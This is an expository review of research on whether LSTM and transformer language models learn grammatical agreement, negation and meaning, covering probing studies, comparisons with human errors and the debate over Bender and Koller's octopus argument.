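Hewitt and colleagues proved that an LSTM can hold a stack of brackets of limited depth, so the limit here comes from what the network learned, not from the LSTM's design. Lakretz and colleagues don't think the network failed because it had too little training text. The Italian training text had about 80 million tokens, while they cite an estimate of fewer than 30 million words for a child's first three years. Long nested sentences are rare in both. Lakretz and colleagues suggest that people may have a similar limit at a greater depth, managing two long dependencies at once but failing on three.

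### The dispute over transformers

Transformers can fail on the inner verb even though they can attend directly to any earlier noun. Lappin (2026), in *LLM and Human Modes of Representation*, describes tests that Lakretz and other colleagues ran in 2022 on five versions of GPT-2 and two of RoBERTa. All the models were almost perfect on short nested sentences such as "The keys that the man holds are for his car". Their accuracy on the inner verb fell below chance when three words were added, as in "The keys that the man near the cabinet holds are for his car".

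Andrew Lampinen objected that the comparison with people was unfair because only the people had received instructions. He put example sentences in the prompts for two versions of the language model Chinchilla, one with 7 billion weights and one with 70 billion. Lappin reports that with two examples, the smaller model did at least as well as people, and better on the more complex sentences, while the larger one did better than people on almost all the nested constructions. Both models improved significantly with eight examples. Lampinen argued that two examples contain less information than the instructions people had received.

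Both Chinchilla models are also far larger than any version of GPT-2, so the examples may not account for the whole difference. Success with examples shows that a model can choose the right verb but doesn't show how it does so. Lappin thinks the advantage of large models comes from having access to far more of the preceding text than people can hold in memory.

For LSTMs, the objection weakens the comparison with people more than it weakens the explanation of the failure. The Italian students practised on 40 sentences before each session, and after every answer they learned whether they were right. The LSTM had no equivalent practice or feedback, so the students' small advantage on the inner verb may be partly due to practice.

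But Lampinen's results come from transformers. The LSTM failed because few of its units carry grammatical number across a phrase, and a prompt changes the values in those units without adding more units. An LSTM also may not retain the examples well enough to use them. The models that Khandelwal and colleagues tested did not use word order beyond about 50 tokens, and eight sentences like the one about the keys take up about 100. None of these studies tested an LSTM with a prompt, so this remains an inference.

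### Whether networks make human errors

If a network processed sentences as people do, it should also make mistakes in the same places. People make more agreement errors when the attractor is in a prepositional phrase than when it is in a relative clause, according to a 1992 study by Bock and Cutting that Lakretz and colleagues describe. Linzen's 2016 network showed the opposite pattern, making about three times as many errors when there was a relative clause. It was tested on sentences from Wikipedia, not on those from the experiments on people, but Linzen and Leonard also reported differences between networks and people in *Distinct patterns of syntactic agreement errors in recurrent networks and humans* (2018).

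Arehalli and Linzen summed up their comparison in the title of a 2020 paper, *Neural Language Models Capture Some, But Not All Agreement Attraction Effects*. They later noted (Arehalli and Linzen, 2024) that no single existing model can make predictions for all the kinds of sentence that psychologists have tested, so an incomplete match is not a weakness peculiar to neural networks.

The most detailed recent comparison is *Diverging Transformer Predictions for Human Sentence Processing*, in which von der Malsburg and Padó compared the surprisal of eleven transformers (124 million to 4 billion weights) with human reading times from 2009. Surprisal is a model's loss on a word, measured here in bits. Researchers assume that people take longer to read words with higher surprisal.

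The first set of sentences had the form "The slogan on the posters were designed". People read the wrong verb "were" faster after "posters" than after "poster", as if the plural noun had made the mistake less noticeable. All eleven models reproduced this effect. On average, the plural noun lowered the surprisal of "were" by 2.4 bits, making it about five times as probable. Most models also predicted faster reading when a plural subject had a wrong singular verb, a case where people had shown no such effect.

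The second set used object relative clauses, as in "The marines who the officer want to promote". As in the short nested sentences, the outer subject is the attractor for the inner verb. The models' predictions differed, and none matched the human pattern. Ten of the eleven models predicted that a singular outer noun would make a correct plural verb easier to read, whereas theories of attraction predict the reverse.

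The models still gave the right verb lower surprisal than the wrong one in these clauses, averaging 11.2 bits against 16.5. So they had learned a good deal about agreement without reproducing human difficulties. The match on the first set may not indicate human-like processing either, since people make such mistakes in writing and the models may have learned them from their training text. Von der Malsburg and Padó left out LSTMs, so their results don't show whether an LSTM's limited memory would make its errors more like people's.

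### When the examples allow two rules

People and networks may also differ in what they can learn. Mitchell and Bowers (2020) found in *Priorless Recurrent Networks Learn Curiously* that recurrent networks learn number agreement even in sentence structures that no natural language uses and that people struggle to process. So the networks' success on English doesn't show that they favour the kinds of structure found in human languages.

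McCoy, Frank and Linzen (2018), in *Revisiting the poverty of the stimulus*, tested for such a preference with sentences that fit two rules equally well. "My walrus can giggle" becomes the same question whether the rule is to move the main verb's auxiliary or the first auxiliary to the front. The rules give different results for "My walrus that will eat can giggle". Moving the main verb's auxiliary gives "Can my walrus that will eat giggle?", while moving the first auxiliary gives "Will my walrus that eat can giggle?" Children learn to move the main verb's auxiliary, although they may rarely hear a sentence that rules out the other rule. Noam Chomsky argued from this that people are born with a constraint to consider only rules based on structure.

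McCoy and colleagues trained encoder-decoder networks, not language models, on 120,000 examples from a small artificial version of English. In some examples the network had to repeat a sentence, and in others it had to turn the sentence into a question. Sentences like the one about the hungry walrus appeared in training only for repetition. The researchers then checked which auxiliary each network put first when turning such sentences into questions. They tested simple recurrent networks, GRUs and LSTMs, each with and without attention, which lets the decoder use the encoder's intermediate states. They trained 100 networks of each of these six designs on each of two versions of the language, 1,200 in all.

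The LSTMs without attention produced 99.9 per cent of new sentences of the familiar kinds exactly right. But on the withheld questions, most LSTMs, with or without attention, chose the first auxiliary almost every time. Only the GRUs with attention chose the main auxiliary clearly more often. The random starting weights also made a large difference, and one LSTM with attention chose the main auxiliary almost every time.

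Linear probes could identify the main auxiliary from the LSTMs' sentence vectors, so the networks had the information they needed for the structural rule but applied the other rule. A probe can thus find structural information that doesn't determine what a network does.

In one version of the language, the auxiliaries were "do", "does" and their negatives, which had to agree with their subjects. All six designs chose the main auxiliary significantly more often in this version. Agreement gives the network evidence about which auxiliary belongs to which noun. A language model trained on ordinary text also receives this evidence, including from sentences whose attractors make the nearest-noun rule fail. It may therefore learn to follow structure without any initial preference for it.

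Even the GRUs with attention applied the whole structural rule, moving the main auxiliary to the front and removing it from its old place, in only 3 per cent of their answers. In 21 per cent they copied the main auxiliary to the front and left both original auxiliaries in place, as in "Could his newt who can giggle could swim?", a mistake that children also make. In another 24 per cent they copied the main auxiliary to the front but deleted the other auxiliary, producing "Could his newt who giggle could swim?" Crain and Nakayama recorded no errors of that kind in their 1987 study of children learning English.

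## From stored information to claims about understanding

"The network encodes the subject's number" may mean only that a probe can predict the number from the hidden state, but it may also suggest the much stronger claim that the network knows a rule of English. The table lists five claims, the evidence each one needs, and what researchers have found for the subject's number in LSTM language models.

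| Claim | Evidence needed | Findings on subject number |
|---|---|---|
| The state contains the number | A probe predicts it better than suitable controls do | Probes were up to 91 per cent accurate when the model chose the right verb |
| The network uses the number | Changing the number in the state changes the choice of verb | Editing the state corrected some errors, and zeroing one unit reduced accuracy to about chance |
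| It uses the number across constructions | The same units matter in many kinds of sentence | They matter across prepositional phrases, but don't handle the inner verb of a nested clause |
| It has a rule for agreement | It chooses correctly with any words and in rare constructions | Good on nonce sentences, poor on some rare constructions |
| It grasps meaning | Depends on what meaning is | Agreement tests don't address this |

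Philosophers also distinguish between containing information and using it (*Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence*, 2025). According to *Representation in large language models* (2025), Harding proposed in 2023 that a network represents a property only if it uses the information to perform some task. By that standard, the LSTM's plural unit would count as a representation, but sentence length in averaged word vectors would not. *Representation in large language models* objects that tying representation to a task makes the claim less general. For example, ablating the number units on "the boys near the car" supports a claim about that construction, and only further tests can extend it to others.

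Whether the LSTM has a rule depends partly on how strict the definition is. Linzen and Baroni write that the number and syntax units implement "a genuine syntax-based rule". They also write that networks seem to rely on a complex array of heuristics, because a full grammar would handle nested clauses correctly. If a rule has to work at any depth of nesting, the LSTM doesn't have one, but people also fail on deeply nested sentences. Some linguists think human grammar is a collection of tricks, and on that view people may have more and better tricks than the LSTM does.

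The first four claims get progressively stronger, but the claim about meaning is of a different kind. A learner of English who writes "the keys is on the table" has broken the agreement rule but may still know what keys are. A network could make every verb agree with its subject without connecting the word "keys" to the objects that open doors.

### Properties of form

Agreement depends on a noun's grammatical number, not on how many objects it refers to. "Scissors" takes "are" even when there is only one pair, and "furniture" takes "is" even when it fills a room. Sentence length and balanced brackets have even less to do with meaning, since a person can check both in a language they can't read.

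Nonce sentences have no sensible meaning, so the LSTMs' success on them is good evidence that the networks track grammatical categories, but it can't be evidence that they understand the words. The sentiment unit that Radford and colleagues found is more closely related to meaning, but favourable and unfavourable reviews also use different words, so a network can learn to distinguish them using the text alone.

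### "Any" and negation

Jumelet and Hupkes (2018), in *Do Language Models Understand Anything?*, chose a test that involves meaning more directly. "Bill did not buy any books" is good English, but "Bill did buy any books" is not. Linguists call "any" a negative polarity item, a word that needs a suitable context such as a negation. No theory yet covers every case, but one defines these contexts by the inferences they allow. "Bill did not buy books" implies "Bill did not buy old books", while "Bill did buy books" does not imply "Bill did buy old books".

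They tested the English LSTM that Gulordava's group had released. From a parsed collection of 11.2 million book sentences, they extracted about 112,000 in which "any", or a related word such as "anything", depends on "not", "n't", "never" or "nobody". They then compared four versions of each sentence:

- Bill did not buy any books (the original).
- Bill did buy any books.
- Bill did not buy some books.
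- Bill did buy some books.

After a negation, the model strongly preferred "any" to "some". Without the negation, it gave "some" the higher probability in about 81 per cent of sentences. Word frequency alone can't explain this reversal.

Comparing the same word with and without the negation is less reliable. Removing the negation made the sentence less probable in 92.7 per cent of cases even when the sentence contained neither "any" nor "some", presumably because phrases like "did buy" are unusual. This probably explains why, contrary to the researchers' expectations, perplexity favoured "some" in the negated sentences.

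They also trained a linear probe to find the scope of the negation, the part of the sentence it applies to. In "The man that died didn't have any relatives, but he died peacefully", the scope is "have any relatives". The probe labelled each word as before the scope, the negation itself, inside the scope, the "any" word, or after the scope. It labelled 89.7 per cent of words correctly using the LSTM's hidden states and 72.5 per cent using averaged word vectors. It got every word right in 56.8 per cent of sentences with the hidden states and 22.1 per cent with the averaged vectors. With the hidden states, it did worst on words after the scope, labelling 75.2 per cent correctly, mostly because of errors in longer sentences.

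Jumelet and Hupkes conclude that the model detects the relationship between "any" and the negative words they tested, and that its hidden states contain information about scope. They don't claim that it understands negation. The effect on "any" faded as the distance from the negation grew. In 47.2 per cent of the sentences the two words were only two positions apart, as in "not buy any", which is close enough for a model that only counts three-word sequences to link them. With only four negative words, the LSTM could also have learned which words "any" tends to come after, without learning what can be inferred from a negated sentence. They suggest testing whether a model can recognize the contexts that allow such inferences.

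### The octopus argument

Bender and Koller (2020), in *Climbing towards NLU*, argue that no amount of success on such tests would show understanding, because a language model has no way to learn meaning. They define form as any observable realization of language, such as marks on a page. Meaning is a relation between forms and what speakers use them for:

M ⊆ E × I

Here E is the set of expressions, I is the set of communicative intents, and M contains each pair (e, i) where people can use e to evoke i. Understanding an expression means working out i from e.

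In their thought experiment, two English speakers, A and B, are stranded on separate islands and send each other messages through an underwater cable. A highly intelligent octopus taps the cable. It has never seen the islands and knows no English, but it is very good at finding statistical patterns and learns to predict B's replies. One day it cuts the cable and answers in B's place.

While A makes small talk, the octopus may pass for B. Then A sends instructions for building a coconut catapult and asks how well it works. The octopus doesn't know what "rope" or "coconut" refers to, so it can't build the catapult, but it can reply "Cool idea, great job!" because B often wrote that. A finds the reply meaningful because she assumes someone meant it. Finally, a bear attacks A, and she asks how to make a weapon from some sticks. The octopus fails because a useful answer requires connecting words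 to real objects.

The argument has three premises:

- Meaning connects language to something outside language.
- A language model's training data contains only form.
- Form alone doesn't carry enough information to reconstruct the connection.

If all three are true, more text or a better network won't help. Bender and Koller defend the third premise with another example, a model trained on all the Java code on GitHub but never shown what any program does when it runs. They think it is absurd to expect this model to execute a program. They acknowledge that real code includes tests that pair inputs with expected outputs. A learner that could recognize and interpret these tests would have some information beyond form.

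The argument covers any system trained only to predict text, so it applies to LSTM language models as much as to transformers. Bender and Koller exclude systems that also learn from images or from labelled relations between sentences. They also gave GPT-2 the request for help with a bear attack, and its reply was useless. That 2019 result is weak evidence about later models, but the argument was not meant to depend on it.

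### Meaning as relations between concepts

*Meaning without reference in large language models* (Piantadosi and Hill, 2022) rejects the first premise, at least as an account of all meaning. It argues that Bender and Koller assume, but don't show, that reference to things in the world is the key to meaning. The terms "justice" and "perpetual motion machine" both mean something, though no one can point to justice as an object and a perpetual motion machine can't exist. People also don't learn "postage stamp" by seeing every possible stamp. If a country made its stamps of glass or sold them entirely online, people would still recognize them as stamps because they are bought to have letters delivered.

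On this view, called conceptual role theory, a concept gets its meaning mostly from its relations to other concepts. A model that has learned how stamps relate to letters, payment and delivery has learned part of what "stamp" means. A model could learn these relations from text because people's concepts shaped the text, much as one can work out a theory of gravity from the moon's movements. Piantadosi and Hill cite a 2021 study by Abdou and colleagues in which a model trained on text recovered key features of how colours relate to one another, although it had never seen a colour.

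They treat reference as one optional part of a concept's role, and think the richest understanding may require perception and action, so they don't claim that language models have everything people have. The octopus therefore has some of the meaning of "coconut" but lacks other parts, such as what one looks like.

Their reply is incomplete because a network of relations could be internally consistent without being about anything. *Meaning and understanding in large language models* (2023) argues that shifting from the world to people's concepts of it weakens the demand for reference but doesn't explain what grounds a model's meanings. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) describes a possible answer from Mandelkern and Linzen. People can refer to the Andromeda galaxy without having seen it because they belong to a community that uses the name, and a model trained on that community's text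 might be able to refer to it in the same way. In a 2022 survey of specialists in language processing, about half agreed that a model trained only on text could understand language in some non-trivial sense.

### What probes can contribute

More accurate probes would do little to change Bender and Koller's view. They already accept that language models learn a good deal about syntax and about which words are similar, but they call similarity a weak reflection of meaning. A probe can't show that a network connects the word "rope" with actual ropes, because the probe's labels come from people who already know what the words mean, and the connection to the world may exist only in those labels.

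Probing matters much more to Piantadosi and Hill, who hold that only a model's internal states, not its design or training data, can show what it means by a word. Their theory requires those states to affect one another in the right ways, so an accurate probe isn't enough even for them. They would need interventions that test more than one kind of prediction. The LSTM's plural unit links "boys" to "greet", which is a very small part of what "plural" means, and the English ablations tested only verb agreement. A better test would check whether changing the unit also makes "both of them" more likely than "he" in the next sentence.

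Even a positive result would not settle the dispute, because the two sides disagree about what meaning is, and that can't be resolved by measuring a network. Piantadosi and Hill would count what the network had encoded as part of the meaning of "plural", while Bender and Koller could still call it a relation between forms.

### Trained networks as theories of language

Claims about grammar don't depend on this dispute, but what they contribute to linguistics is still unclear. In *On the proper role of linguistically-oriented deep net analysis in linguistic theorizing*, Baroni (2022) looked at 514 citations of the 2016 agreement study by Linzen and colleagues and found only six from theoretical linguistics. He thinks one reason is that researchers present networks as blank slates, whose success would show that children need no innate grammar.

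Networks are biased toward some rules over others before they see any data. Baroni describes an experiment by Kharitonov and Chaabouni in which networks were trained on four examples: "aabaa" gives "b", "bbabb" gives "a", "aaaaa" gives "a" and "bbbbb" gives "b". In each example, the output is both the middle letter and the third letter, so either rule fits. The rules give different answers for the new string "aaabaaa", whose middle letter is "b" and third letter is "a". LSTMs with attention and transformers strongly favored the middle letter, while LSTMs without attention and convolutional networks favored the third. All of them had the same data, so the difference must come from their design.

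Baroni therefore proposes treating a network design as a general theory of language and a trained network as a grammar that predicts which sentences speakers will accept. Like any theory, these should make new predictions. His main example is the work on nested clauses, which he took part in. It used the LSTM's number units to predict where people would make errors.

He acknowledges that the field rarely works this way. That project took about four years, and by the end many engineers considered LSTMs obsolete. At a 2018 workshop on analysing language networks, 12 of the 13 relevant papers studied LSTMs. Two years later, all nine relevant papers studied transformers, and none gave a linguistic reason for the choice. Another difficulty is that a design's preferences can vary from task to task. In McCoy and colleagues' question-formation experiment, most LSTMs with attention followed word order.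 The random starting weights also affected the outcome, and a theory whose predictions depend on them is hard to test.

A network's success is also weak evidence of how people do the same thing, since two systems can give the same answers by different means. Linzen and Baroni point out that children hear at most about 10 million words a year, while T5, a transformer from 2019, trained on well over 100 billion. The gap is much smaller for Gulordava's LSTMs, but they learned from Wikipedia, while children learn from conversation about things that they and the other speaker can both see. A network's success can show that a particular innate principle isn't necessary for learning a pattern, but not that children learn without that principle.

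### Grammaticality and probability

If a trained network is a grammar, it has to distinguish sentences that break the rules from sentences that are merely unlikely. *Implicit Representations of Grammaticality in Language Models* (Wang, Qiu and colleagues, 2026) gives the example "The key to the cabinets are on the table". This sentence is ungrammatical, but people are probably more likely to produce it than a long, correct sentence about a key too rusty to fit its keyhole. Katzir argued in 2023 that language models do not make this distinction, because they learn only what is likely.

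Hu, Wilcox and colleagues (2025, *What Can String Probability Tell Us About Grammaticality?*) used 280,000 sentence pairs in English and Chinese to examine when probability is a useful guide to grammaticality. Probability was informative when two sentences had almost the same meaning, but it separated unrelated grammatical and ungrammatical sentences poorly. This supports the agreement test, which compares two forms of one verb after the same words.

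Wang and colleagues instead looked for grammaticality in the hidden states of six transformers. They damaged copies of 50,000 sentences from news and books by inserting, deleting or shuffling words, then trained linear probes to tell the originals from the damaged copies. On sets of sentences that people had judged, the probes detected grammaticality better than the models' own probabilities did. They were worse than probability at telling plausible sentences from implausible ones, as expected if they mainly detect grammar. The correlation between probe scores and probabilities ranged from 0.09 to 0.47. Probes trained only on English also usually outperformed probability in six other languages.

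Li and Kim (2026), in *Linear representations of grammaticality in neural language models*, used an even simpler probe on 25 transformers. They averaged the states for grammatical sentences (μ₁) and for ungrammatical ones (μ₀), and took the difference:

θ = μ₁ − μ₀

After centring the states, they classified a new sentence with state x as grammatical if θ·x was above zero. This linear probe has little capacity to memorize examples, and they also compared it with probes built from shuffled labels. The direction θ generalized across many grammatical rules and, to some degree, across languages. Other properties of the sentences, such as plausibility, could not fully explain the results.

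These results count against Katzir's claim that the distinction is foreign to language models, though not against every objection to treating the models as theories of human language. Because the results come from probes, they don't show that the models use grammaticality to choose words. Wang and colleagues could also recover much of the sentence's probability from the same hidden states, so the models encode both grammaticality and probability. A stronger test would shift a hidden state along θ before the verb and measure whether the model becomes more likely to choose the wrong form.
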